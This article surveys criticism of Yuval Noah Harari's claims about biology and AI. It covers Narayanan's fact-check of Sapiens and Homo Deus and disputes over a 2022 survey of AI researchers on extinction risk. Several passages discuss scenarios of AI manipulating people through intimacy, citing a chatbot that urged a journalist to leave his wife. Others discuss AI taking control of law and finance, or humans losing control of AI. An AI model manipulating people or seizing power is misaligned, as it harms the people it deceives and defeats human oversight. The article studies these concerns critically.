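# Criticism of Yuval Noah Harari's claims about science and AI

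## What Harari claims, and who disputes it

Yuval Noah Harari (born 1976) is an Israeli historian who writes bestselling books about the whole of human history and, since the mid-2010s, about how biology and artificial intelligence (AI) may change humanity's future. Scientists, AI researchers and book reviewers dispute much of what he says about biology and AI, and he trained in neither field. His publisher, Penguin Random House, lists an Oxford doctorate from 2002 and a lectureship in history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His early work was about medieval and early modern warfare. The Week's *India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans* (2025) mentions books on assassinations and abductions in the age of chivalry and on Renaissance soldiers' memoirs.

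*Sapiens* grew out of an undergraduate course. According to History News Network's *Yuval Noah Harari's History of Everyone, Ever*, the course's twenty lectures became the book's twenty chapters. The book appeared in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. *Homo Deus* (2016 in English) is about the future, *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) is about the present, and *Nexus* (2024) is about information networks and AI. *Sapiens* alone has sold 25 million copies, according to Penguin's *About Yuval Noah Harari*. The moderator who introduced Harari at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 said his books had sold more than 50 million copies in total, in 65 languages.

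Powerful people read Harari and share stages with him. In *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari*, written for The Atlantic, the historian Daniel Immerwahr reported that Bill Gates supplied a blurb for *Sapiens*, that Mark Zuckerberg promoted it and that Harari employs about 15 people to manage his affairs. In 2018 Harari spoke on the main stage at Davos, in a slot between Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron, according to a New Yorker profile reposted by CFHU. In November 2026 a Microsoft website published The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance*, a conversation between Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, the company's AI chief.

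### From algorithms to agents

The oldest of the disputed claims is that "organisms are algorithms". An algorithm is a series of steps for reaching a result or a decision. In *Homo Deus* Harari gives the example of a baboon that sees bananas near a lion and has to weigh its hunger against the danger. Harari says the baboon's nerves and hormones carry out this calculation, and its fear or boldness is the result. He extends this to human feelings and choices. He is more cautious in the book's closing pages, where he presents the idea as a dogma on which science is converging and asks whether organisms might be more than algorithms. The same book describes Dataism, the view that organisms are data processors and that better processors should take over. Harari warns against Dataism, but he relies on its view of biology for much of the book.

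Harari then predicts that algorithms without consciousness may soon know us better than we know ourselves, because they can gather more data about a person's body and behaviour than the person can keep track of. This forecast doesn't depend on his claim that organisms are algorithms. Meteorologists predict storms by computer without assuming that storms are algorithms, and a shop's software might likewise guess a customer's next purchase better than the customer could, whether or not organisms are algorithms. A biologist could therefore refute Harari's claim about organisms without refuting his forecast, and a good recommendation system is not evidence that the claim is true.

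Harari's best-known claim about AI is that it has "hacked the operating system of our civilisation". He made it in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, published in The Economist on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The operating system he meant is language, and the AI is large language models such as GPT-4, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. He had used the same image a month earlier in a New York Times essay, quoted by the Hannah Arendt Center (2023), and he set out the whole argument that April in a talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (Harari, 2023).

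Harari's argument starts from cooperation, which Klein (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*, calls his one major topic. A lone human loses to a bear, but thousands of humans acting together do not. Harari says strangers cooperate because they believe the same stories, among which he counts gods, laws, nations, money and human rights, which nobody will find in DNA. Banknotes are only paper, and more than 90% of money is only entries in computers, but both have value because people accept what bankers and finance ministers tell them. The New Atlantis, reviewing *Sapiens*, found this a curious theory of progress, since it has humanity advancing only once people start making things up. All these stories consist of words, images or sounds, and until recently only humans could compose them. A printing press can only copy a book, whereas a language model can write one.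 Harari concludes that anything that masters language can come to shape a society's laws, money and religion, even without consciousness or a robot body.

Harari argues that AI could go from producing words to controlling people mostly through intimacy. He said in the talk that social media companies had competed for people's attention, and that with the new systems the competition would be for their attachment. The longer someone chats with a bot, the better it can tailor its messages to that person. His evidence was the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job for announcing in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari thought Lemoine was most probably wrong, but was struck that a chatbot had led him to risk a lucrative job on its behalf. He ended with democracy, which he defines as a conversation, and argued that this conversation fails if citizens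 cannot tell whether they are arguing with a person or a machine. The first law he asked for would therefore require AI to disclose that it is AI.

The weak joint here is between supply and belief. The economist Pierre Lemieux, who answered the essay on Econlib, thought it more sophisticated than the usual scare about machines, but one of his readers replied that political text has never been scarce. Attention is scarce, and a million bots do not create more of it. Intimacy gives Harari a partial answer, since a bot that has befriended someone already has that person's attention. One engineer is thin evidence about hundreds of millions of users, though. The argument also passes over much of what holds institutions up. Money keeps its value partly because tax offices demand it and courts enforce debts, and a machine that writes a persuasive story about money does not thereby command a court.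 (Harari could reply that judges and police act on words too. That is fair, but "language" then covers almost everything people do together, and mastery of it tells us less about power than it first seemed to.)

In 2023 Harari still mostly called AI systems "tools", but he has since dropped the word. *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Gardels's 2024 interview about *Nexus*, introduces AI as an "alien agent" instead. In this usage, a tool is a thing that people use, and an agent is a thing that makes decisions by itself. Nuclear energy is a tool, however destructive, because humans choose between the power station and the bomb. Harari explained the distinction most plainly at Davos in January 2026, in a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that a person decides whether a knife is used to cut salad or to commit murder,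 but AI is a knife that decides for itself. On this view AI is the first technology that is an agent, and GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari* quotes his political conclusion that it is the first that "can take power away from us".

Calling AI an "agent" proves little by itself, because computer scientists have long used the word for any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, including thermostats. Harari uses it in a stronger sense, for something that makes choices no human made, and by 2026 that is a fairly ordinary description of software that plans and carries out long tasks. It is harder to say who is responsible for those choices. In the same speech he compared AIs to immigrants who would probably be loyal to "some corporation or government across the ocean". But to everyone else, a system that is loyal to its owner looks much like the owner's tool. Harari does not explain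 how this fits with AI making its own choices, and much of the argument about corporate power depends on that.

### His position in 2026

Harari does not say that AI is conscious. At Davos he said there was no evidence that AIs feel anything, though they can describe love better than a poet can. In July he told El País that AI might become a "great manipulative psychopath", which fits that view and appears in the headline of Jiménez Barca (2026), *Yuval Noah Harari*. His claims about thinking are conditional. He says that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people, and that if laws are made of words, AI will take over the legal system. He tends to drop the condition as he goes on, and by the end of the passage he says AI will take over everything made of words. He then asked the leaders at Davos whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal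 persons, able to own property and file lawsuits as companies can.

Harari's most widely circulated forecast came in August, in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. A month earlier she had interviewed Elon Musk, who expects, according to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), that AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans will no longer be in control in ten. Harari accepted the ten-year forecast if AI development keeps accelerating, but he rejected the idea that this was inevitable. In the Russian translation of his interview, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he says that people still have control in 2026, and that talk of inevitability lets the richest man in the world present himself as helpless.

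Reports differ on what Harari said about a nearer date, 2028. According to the Russian site's introduction, he said humanity could lose control of AI as early as that year. The headline of El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), from Chile, quotes him as saying that by 2028 we might have crossed some critical thresholds. A summary in Chinese and English, cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI*, also has this milder version, and gives 2036 as the point by which it will almost certainly be too late. The milder wording is probably his, in which case critics who attack him for predicting the loss of control in 2028 are responding to a journalist's wording. According to the same summary, he wants an immediate ban on legal personhood for AI and another on AI that poses as human or pretends to be conscious.

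Finance was his main example in August. He argued that few people understand the bond market now, and that AI will devise financial instruments nobody understands, until humans understand their own economy no better than cows understand the cheques and shares that govern their lives. He offered cryptocurrency as a sign that trust is already moving from people to AI, and in the Russian version he calls it, in essence, money that AI created. That is wrong, because human programmers designed Bitcoin, and its software follows fixed, published rules that contain nothing a computer scientist would call AI. His larger point, about people who trust a system because no banker runs it, may still hold. But he treats "algorithm" and "AI" as the same thing when it suits the story, and his critics cite slips of this kind.

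On 5 October he appeared in London with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. In the extract published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), Ressa asks how much time is left to act, and he answers, "Nobody has any idea." When she asks whether development should stop or pause, he says that is "obviously not what we advocate" and points to the benefits of AI in medicine and transport. He wants people to use existing AI for such purposes rather than race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to Radio Ecoshock, he signed the 2023 letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4. The systems he now wants to use are well past that level. This doesn't strictly contradict the letter, since the six months would have ended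 long ago, but the limit he supports has risen with the technology.

He also told Ressa that history and evolution offer no case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. This is too strong as a claim about biology, and a scientist would have hedged it. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, makes infected rats less afraid of cats, and human infants get much of what they want from adults. Neither example is very reassuring about AI.

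In late November the Indian daily Mathrubhumi (2026) reported Harari as saying that there is no way to predict the next decade, which seems to conflict with his ten-year forecast. The two statements are compatible if the forecast only describes where the present course leads, as he put it in August, but not if it predicts a date.

### The critics

Scientists mostly accuse Harari of getting facts wrong. The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan made the fullest case in a 2022 essay, where she called him a "science populist", by which she meant a gifted storyteller who wins an audience with sensational accounts of science that leave out doubt. The anthropologist Hallpike (2019), in *A Response to Yuval*, similarly questioned whether *Sapiens* is a work of science, beginning with its notion of culture. Such critics can also find material in Harari's speeches. At Davos, he said that AIs had coined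 a word for humans, "the watchers", and his only stated source was that he had heard it that day. But the biologist Deric Bownds, in *Yuval Harari's vision of the end of human history* (2023), praised the Economist essay for its clear thinking and saved long passages of it.

AI researchers complain of hype, meaning claims, hopeful or fearful, that credit AI systems with more ability than the evidence shows. Fortune (2023) set Harari's warnings beside two dismissals. Yann LeCun, one of the so-called godfathers of AI, then at Meta, had called fears of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", and Nick Clegg, a Meta executive, had called language models "quite stupid". Neither man was answering Harari in particular, and both worked for a company that builds such models. Such complaints can also become outdated. Clegg limited his remark to models in their current form, and the models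 have changed a great deal since. Those changes also weaken Lemieux's doubt, expressed in 2023, that artificial minds could advance quickly.

A third group accepts that AI does harm but says that Harari's sort of warning misidentifies the cause. AI ethics critics such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms and from corporate power. Their concerns include what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff named surveillance capitalism, the practice of making money by recording and influencing people's behaviour. In a July 2023 Fortune column about Harari's fears, Vanham (2023) made the related point that the great suffering of the 19th and early 20th centuries came from unequal access to technology's riches and from deliberate human decisions to wage war, not from any Frankenstein's monster.

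The charge that Harari ignores companies is hard to defend as a description of him in 2026. In Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), he explains why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. The headline of another interview by the same journalist, *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les resultan irrelevantes* (Abe, 2026), describes those companies as indifferent to compassion and democracy. Harari had already warned in the 2023 talk that whoever controlled the new AI advisers would become extremely powerful. The charge is stronger against the idea of AI as an agent, which can make a company's decision look like a machine's.

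Reviewers find the arguments thin. The Economist called *Homo Deus* "a glib work" years before it published him on AI. The philosopher Gernot Böhme objected to Harari's grand narrative as a whole. In *Harari*, Böhme (2023) tried to free people from this narrative, which he thought left them fixed on prophecies of redemption or doom, and proposed a different way of asking what the human self is. *Nexus* drew more sceptical reviews. It argues, according to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, that digital anarchy threatens democracy as much as digital totalitarianism does.

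Carole Cadwalladr, the journalist who hosted the London event, describes herself in The Nerve as "pretty sceptical of AI doomers". But she says Harari was right about the threat from Silicon Valley when she interviewed him in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

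## Darshana Narayanan's fact-check of Sapiens and Homo Deus

Darshana Narayanan earned her doctorate at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute and spent a decade studying the calls of marmoset monkeys. In 2022, Current Affairs published her essay *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*. She checked *Sapiens* with help from colleagues in neuroscience and evolutionary biology, and concluded that its errors were too numerous and substantial to dismiss as nit-picking. She calls Harari "in many ways" a fraud and says that science populists like him promote false crises and then present themselves as having the answers.

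Narayanan explains how such a book escaped correction by quoting Steven Gunn, who supervised Harari's doctorate at Oxford. Gunn said that *Sapiens* leapfrogged expert criticism by asking questions so large that nobody could say this bit or that bit was wrong. Narayanan takes this as a startling admission that his former pupil had dodged fact-checking. The remark is milder in its original setting, the New Yorker profile reposted by CFHU. Gunn was explaining why specialists had not scoffed at Harari as they had at earlier writers of world history, and he attributed it to scale, since Harari was building "an extremely big model" of an extremely big process. Scale protects only the big claims, however, because a zoologist can still check a sentence about cheetahs.

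The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne provided the most useful test of Narayanan's essay in *A critique of Yuval Harari's popular-science writing* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022). He sorted her examples into trivial, middling and serious, and thought "careless" was a fairer word than "fraud". He had not read Harari's books, so he was judging only the evidence she presented, which came from five passages of *Sapiens* and a few of *Homo Deus*. She picked those passages because they looked wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often Harari makes mistakes.

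### Five passages from *Sapiens*

Harari writes that lions and other top predators are full of self-confidence after millions of years of dominion, whereas humans rose so quickly that we remain anxious, which makes us "doubly cruel and dangerous". He attributes many wars and ecological catastrophes to this hasty rise. Narayanan asks what a self-confident lion would look like and points out that the text gives no source. The anthropologist Hallpike had already objected that a species is not a person and cannot remember having been the underdog of the savannah. Coyne classed the passage as trivial, as purple prose. That seems too kind, given how much history Harari uses the idea to explain. He presents a guess as fact, which is what Narayanan means by science populism.

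Harari says that chimpanzees fight "shoulder to shoulder against baboons, cheetahs and enemy chimpanzees". The biologist Hjalmar Turesson told Narayanan that cheetahs and chimpanzees live in different parts of Africa, and that Harari probably meant leopards. Turesson's correction is right, but it doesn't affect Harari's argument.

Harari's claim that many animals, "including all ape and monkey species, have vocal languages", has drawn more serious criticism. Narayanan replies that a language is a rule-bound system of symbols that refer to the world and to one another, and that a monkey's alarm call carries information without being part of such a system. She says everyone in the field agrees that language is unique to humans. Coyne backed her and counted this among the serious errors. But Harari was using the word loosely. His wording is wrong by the standards of undergraduate biology, but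 he does not think that monkeys talk as people do. The same chapter's argument depends on a difference between human language and every other kind, which is that only humans can talk about things that do not exist.

Research since 2022 has made her claim of unanimity harder to defend, beginning with work on marmosets, the species she studied. *Vocal labeling of others by nonhuman primates* (Oren, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) reports that marmosets recorded in pairs used particular calls to label one another and responded more reliably to calls directed at them. Until then, biologists had known only humans, dolphins and elephants to do this. *Hallmarks of social action in the vocal turn-taking of wild common marmosets* (2026) reports that wild marmosets also exchange calls in something like conversational turns.

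The boldest claim is about compositionality in bonobos, the building of larger meanings out of meaningful parts. A "blond dancer" is someone who is blond and who dances, but a "bad dancer" is someone who dances badly, so one word changes what the other contributes. Linguists call this second kind nontrivial, and many thought that only humans had it. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) reported three nontrivial combinations in wild bonobos. One joins a call meaning roughly "pay attention to me" with one meaning "I am excited", and seems to signal distress. Even so, Smithsonian magazine's *There Might Be Something Human in the Way Bonobos Communicate* quotes Townsend as saying "We would never say that bonobos have language".

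The bonobo result may not hold up. The team recorded 336 features of the circumstances around each of 735 calls, placed the calls on a statistical map according to those features, and treated distances on the map as differences in meaning. Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, fed random data through the same procedure. About 5% of runs would be expected to produce at least one significant result, but 34.5% did, and 84.3% did when the random data kept the gaps in the original data. They then shuffled the labels on the real calls 10,000 times, and about 26% of the shuffled sets separated the call types at least as well as the true labels did. Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, objected that the bonobo team offered no general rule for deriving the meaning of a combination from the meanings of its parts, so each pair of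 calls might just be a unit with its own use.

More recent results are mixed. *Primate Communication May Follow Grammar Patterns Once Thought Uniquely Human* (Cockerill, September 2026) describes growing evidence of nested patterns in primate communication, and the Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees learn when to use some of their calls* reports that chimpanzees learn the meaning of their "raspberry" sound instead of inheriting it. But *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity* (2026) reports no sign that two macaques and a bonobo trained in symbols use the order of a sequence to resolve an ambiguity. The definition of language is also disputed. According to *One Biology and the Status of Humans* (2025), some biological definitions of language do not make humans unique. So Narayanan was wrong to say "everyone", though most people who study these calls would still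 correct Harari's sentence.

Harari uses the Waorani of Ecuador to argue that violence has declined "largely" because of the rise of the state. He says they are violent because they live deep in the forest "without army, police or prisons". Narayanan grants that they once had some of the highest homicide rates in the world, but says they have lived in relative peace since the early 1970s, still without police or prisons of their own. She cites Anders Smolka, a plant geneticist who volunteered on an eco-tourism project there in 2015 and is sure he would have heard if spearings were still a concern.

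This makes Harari's present tense look out of date but does less damage to his argument. The killing declined after American missionaries arrived in the late 1950s, and oil companies and schools followed, so the Waorani of the 1970s were hardly an isolated stateless people. The anthropologists Clayton and Carole Robarchek, who lived among them, thought that they largely chose to stop once they saw a way out of their feuds, which helps Narayanan more than Harari. But spearing had not ended. In 2013, two years before Smolka's visit, members of an isolated neighbouring group, the Taromenane, speared a Waorani couple, and a Waorani party killed perhaps 30 people in revenge. Ecuadorian police later arrested several of the raiders. Coyne, who called this a middling error, noticed that Narayanan never says how violent the Waorani are now compared with an average society. One small people is poor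 evidence for or against a theory of the state.

In the last passage, Harari writes that human abilities, needs and desires "have a genetic basis", and asks why engineers should not make genius or faithful humans if they can make genius mice and monogamous voles. Narayanan answers that genes do not fully determine how people turn out. She says that people with low activity of the MAO-A gene are on average more prone to violence, but those who grow up in loving homes very often thrive. She also says that babies whose mothers drank a lot of carrot juice late in pregnancy like carrot-flavoured cereal, without any gene for liking carrots.

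All this counts against the idea that anyone could hard-wire fidelity. It does not contradict the claim that abilities have a genetic basis, because a trait can depend on both genes and upbringing. Coyne accused Narayanan of attacking a theory no geneticist holds, that everyone with a given mutation behaves alike. He added that evolved genes run much of the machinery by which the environment switches other genes on and off. Stetson, in *The Public Intellectual Paradox*, doubts the MAO-A findings, which come from a period when geneticists used samples far too small for the effects they were looking for. Stetson also says that Narayanan endorses the inheritance of acquired changes in gene activity. This is unfair, because her example is of sugar altering an animal's own taste neurons, and she does not say that its offspring inherit the change.

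A footnote in Narayanan's essay quotes *Homo Deus* on the prospect of rewriting the code of a dangerous gene, and then doing the same for autism, "stupidity" and obesity. Coyne called this a serious error because the genetic code, the table that matches DNA triplets to amino acids, is fixed. Harari plainly meant the sequence of a particular gene, which can be edited. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a deadly metabolic disorder by editing a single letter of a gene. The real problem is the leap to autism and intelligence, because those traits involve many genes, each with a small effect.

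Harari gives the mouse genome as about 2.5 billion bases and the human genome as about 2.9 billion, and says that the human genome is 14% larger. By his figures it is 16% larger (2.9 ÷ 2.5 = 1.16). The 14% comes from dividing the difference by the size of the human genome instead of the mouse genome (0.4 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.14). Neither biologist remarked on this error. It is harmless, but Harari's inference is unsound because he treats genome length as a measure of complexity, and an onion has about five times as much DNA as a person.

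### Two forecasts

In *Homo Deus*, Harari wrote that the era of human helplessness before natural epidemics "is probably over", and that major epidemics would probably endanger humankind in future only if humans created them "in the service of some ruthless ideology". He was wrong about this, as COVID-19 showed three years after the English edition was published. When Narayanan wrote, the official death toll was above six million, and some estimates put the true toll at 12 to 22 million. She says nobody made the virus to serve an ideology, whether it came from a wild animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan.

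Whether humanity is helpless against epidemics is more arguable. In a February 2021 Financial Times essay, Harari maintained that the pandemic had shown humanity to be far from helpless. He wrote that science had made epidemics manageable and that the deaths resulted from bad political decisions. *Homo Deus* had already allowed that an unknown strain of flu might sweep the globe and kill millions, and predicted that people would then see it as an inexcusable human failure. The speed with which vaccines arrived also supports him. But the 2021 essay does not address the prediction about ruthless ideologies, which was the part that needed correcting.

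Coyne thought the forecast was unfounded but not a serious error, and that many people probably shared it. He was more troubled that Harari later appeared as an authority on the pandemic. Narayanan lists Harari's appearances on NPR, BBC Newsnight and several other programmes, but Coyne noted that she gives no example of harmful misinformation from any of them.

Harari's general defence is that he does not really make predictions. New Politics, in a long attack on his books, collects his disclaimers that the scenarios in *Sapiens* are "just stimulants for your imagination" and that the predictions in *Homo Deus* are an invitation to change the future. It contrasts these with his flat statements that the algorithms "are watching you right now" and will soon monitor every heartbeat. Such statements are inconsistent with his defence, and readers can't tell from a general disclaimer which forecasts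 to discount.

In his other forecast, made during the pandemic, Harari imagined a government that makes every citizen wear a bracelet to measure temperature and heart rate. He said this might stop an epidemic within days, but that anyone who could follow his body's responses as he watched a video clip would also learn what makes him laugh, cry or get "really, really angry". Narayanan replies that nobody can read emotions from such measurements without context, because an old enemy, a new lover and a cup of coffee can all make the heart thump. She quotes the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who says that facial movements have no inherent emotional meaning "to be read like words on a page". A 2019 review led by Barrett found that people scowl in only about 30% of episodes of anger and also scowl for other reasons.

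European lawmakers took much the same view in the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024, which cites "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of systems that infer emotions, because expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within one person. The Act bans such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover government surveillance of the general public, the use that worried Harari.

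Harari's example is also better than Narayanan's reply allows, because the watcher in it has some context, namely which clip is playing. Software has become much better at using such context. In 2025 psychologists at Bern and Geneva reported that language models scored about 80% on tests of emotional understanding, against 56% for people, though the tests used written descriptions of situations and no physiological measurements. None of this shows that a machine can reliably read feelings from a wristband, but a dictatorship may not need one that can. Harari told the New Yorker, in the profile reposted by CFHU, that such judgements need not be perfectly accurate to outperform humans. A regime could also jail people over bad readings as easily as good ones. Narayanan has a similar fear, and warns that employers and security services will trust algorithms that do not work.

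### Dataism and surveillance capitalism

Narayanan's argument about AI starts from Dataism, the view that organisms are data processors. Harari writes in *Homo Deus* that Dataism may look eccentric but has "already conquered most of the scientific establishment". Narayanan checked the footnote and found four books. One is by a scientist, César Hidalgo, and the others are by a music publicist, a trend forecaster and a magazine publisher. This is the best check in her essay, because the claim is large and anyone can look up the footnote. A weaker claim would have been easy to defend. Even The New Atlantis, which was critical of *Sapiens*, observed that biologists increasingly describe life in terms of information and complex systems, though a biologist can do that without thinking that humanity is obsolete.

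Harari can say that he only describes Dataism. Narayanan calls this sneaky because a view that has conquered science no longer sounds like somebody's opinion. She is right about the effect on the reader, but she is less careful when she answers the Dataists' argument as if it were Harari's own. They hold that humans are superior to chickens only because humans process more data, so a machine that processed still more would be superior to humans. She replies that chickens see violet and some ultraviolet light and track motion better than we do, but this does not show that a chicken takes in more data overall.

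Her main objection is that living things change their surroundings as well as process what reaches them. A beaver that dams a stream makes a lake that every other creature there has to live with. Humans remake their surroundings, and one another's, far more than beavers do, and she concludes that algorithms can hardly predict whom we will love, how well we will do at work or whether we will commit a crime. She has good grounds for doubting hiring software, since she could find no peer-reviewed evidence that it predicts performance. But Harari is comparing algorithms with the people who now make these judgments, and an algorithm can judge poorly and still do better than they do. When he met the psychologist Steven Pinker in 2019, according to the profile reposted by CFHU, Pinker pushed back against his alarm by pointing out that simple statistics have beaten doctors' intuition for seventy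 years and could have forecast job performance and reoffending too.

Narayanan also assured readers that AI would not rule the world or take all our jobs any time soon, if ever. Elon Musk had said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in under five years. She answered flatly that he was wrong, and his date was indeed too early. She cited François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who had called algorithms with minds of their own science fiction "for the foreseeable future". Chollet's view has since changed considerably. In December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on a reasoning test he had designed to resist memorisation, he called it a surprising and important leap, though not yet general intelligence. A month later he co-founded a company, Ndea, to build general intelligence himself. AI systems proved famous open conjectures in 2026, so her assurance now looks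 at least as rash as the forecasts she attacked.

Narayanan's main point is that Harari's story diverts attention from the technology companies, a complaint that the AI ethics critics also make. She relies on Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism. In Narayanan's summary, Google invented this way of steering people for profit and Facebook perfected it, with echo chambers and political polarisation as by-products. Naming the model matters because people invented it and can therefore abolish it, whereas describing algorithms as rising to supremacy makes the outcome sound inevitable.

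Harari discusses surveillance openly. In 2019 he asked an Israeli audience to imagine somebody "in Beijing or San Francisco" who knows the most intimate details about every member of parliament and army officer, and he said that those who control data will control the world. In the same profile, he says he doesn't try to be a threat to technology entrepreneurs. He attributed some of the harm done by a company like Facebook to bugs that "good engineers" were trying to fix. Zuboff disagrees, because she sees manipulation as what the company sells, which gives it every reason not to remove it. On the evidence of 2019, Narayanan's charge was fair if it means that Harari was too gentle with the companies. His tone towards them has hardened a good deal since then.

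### Reception

ThePrint's *Is Israeli writer Yuval Harari a real scholar or a fake* presented the essay to Indian readers alongside older criticisms. The philosopher Galen Strawson had called *Sapiens* "exaggerated and sensationalist" in 2014. Hallpike's 2017 review disputed the book's anthropology at length, including its claim that early kingdoms could not grow without written records, although many African kingdoms did.

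Stetson, defending Harari, attributes much of the hostility towards him to envy of his sales. This is impossible to test and doesn't answer the criticisms, since an envious critic can still be right about the facts. Stetson's better argument is that popular books always simplify specialist work so that general readers will finish them. This excuses the passage on lions more easily than the footnote on Dataism, where a more modest sentence would have been just as readable.

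ThePrint's article contains no reply from Harari to Narayanan. He seems to avoid such quarrels, and his husband and manager, Itzik Yahav, once teased him that when somebody says something he dislikes, "You just shut up." But the New Yorker had questioned him about accuracy two years before her essay, and his answers, in the profile reposted by CFHU, support her case better than most of her own examples do. *Homo Deus* tells of a Hong Kong investment firm that appointed an algorithm to its board. According to the article cited in Harari's footnote, no such appointment took place. Harari was untroubled and said his larger point about the advance of AI still held. The profile also discussed a story in *Sapiens* about a Native American who gives the Apollo 11 astronauts a message to carry to the moon. The message turns out to mean that the astronauts have come to steal the land. The book says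 the story may be a legend, and the story goes back to a monologue by the television host Johnny Carson. "It doesn't matter—it's a good story," Harari said at first. Then he reconsidered and said that it did matter how he presented it, and that he thought he had taken care to let intelligent readers see that it might not have happened.

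## Objections from AI researchers to Harari's 2023 warnings

Harari's first major warning about chatbots appeared in the New York Times on 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. His co-authors, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for campaigning against addictive social media. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone. They cited a 2022 survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers", half of whom, they said, put the chance that future AI would cause human extinction, or something as permanent and severe, at 10% or more.

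### The aeroplane and the survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that staff wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. A total of 738 replied, some only in part, for a response rate of 17%. They qualified by having written a paper, which is a looser requirement than having built the technology, as the engineers in the plane analogy had.

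Far fewer than 700 people answered a question specifically about extinction, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by randomly assigning respondents different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later write-up by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 149 people estimated the chance of AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment, with a median answer of 5%. Another 162 estimated the chance of this happening through human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, the figure Harari and his co-authors used.

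Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, criticised Harari by name for this. He divided 162 by 4,271 to get a response rate of 4%. That figure is unfair, because most of the others never saw the question. Grace's *FAQ* explains that respondents to the 2023 survey, which had much the same design, answered nearly every question they were shown. The 162 were a random subset of respondents, so the sample is small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, but not biased. Of the 559 people who estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example, 48% put it at 10% or more. The essay's "half" was therefore about right, although its "over 700" was wrong. The essay also left out the hopeful answers. On average, respondents gave an extremely good outcome a 24% chance and an extremely bad one 14%.

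The next day, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) wrote on Twitter that the essay's aeroplane comparison was wildly misleading, because engineers calculate the risk of a crash from well-understood physics and a great deal of data, whereas the survey's figures were "just made-up numbers". The survey's results are good evidence for this. Extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI overall, yet its median estimate was twice as high. AI Impacts suggested that this was due either to chance or to the common habit of finding a detailed story more likely than a vague one.

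Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. She values them because people used to say that nobody in AI was worried, and because a decision to rush ahead also relies on a guess. This reasonable defence supports part of the comparison, since passengers would get off a plane if its engineers guessed that it had a 10% chance of crashing, without waiting for a measured rate. The word "built" is the weaker part. Sundin likened the survey to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets, since in 2022 nobody knew how to build the kind of AI the question was about.

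Later surveys have produced similar but slightly less pessimistic answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six venues. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%, but the share of people who put it at 10% or more had fallen from 48% to 38%. On three questions about extinction or disempowerment, the share giving 10% or more was 41%, 47% and 51%. People who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so a worried minority did not produce the result. In a separate 2022 study, forecasters with good track records were much less worried than AI experts, with a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, compared with the experts' 3%.

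Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the six venues included none of the top AI ethics conferences. In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

### Fluency and manipulation

Giansiracusa's best objection was to the claim that AI, by mastering language, was seizing "the master key to civilization". Giansiracusa said that fluency alone does not give AI the power to manipulate, because a manipulator has to see the effect of his words. Donald Trump could watch his crowds and learn what they did after his speeches, and Google knows which advertisements people click on, but GPT-4 produced text and received no information about whether readers acted on it. It might manipulate somebody by accident,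 as when a Microsoft chatbot urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, but it could not plan to.

Harari and colleagues had asked what would happen when computers became as unbeatable in art, politics or religion as they are at chess. Chess has fixed rules and a defined win, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Giansiracusa replied that nobody has even defined winning in these other fields. That is true of art and religion, but an election has a clear winner. However, elections happen only once every few years, and nobody can replay them. To master political persuasion as it mastered chess, a machine would need some quick, easy way to measure whether its words had worked.

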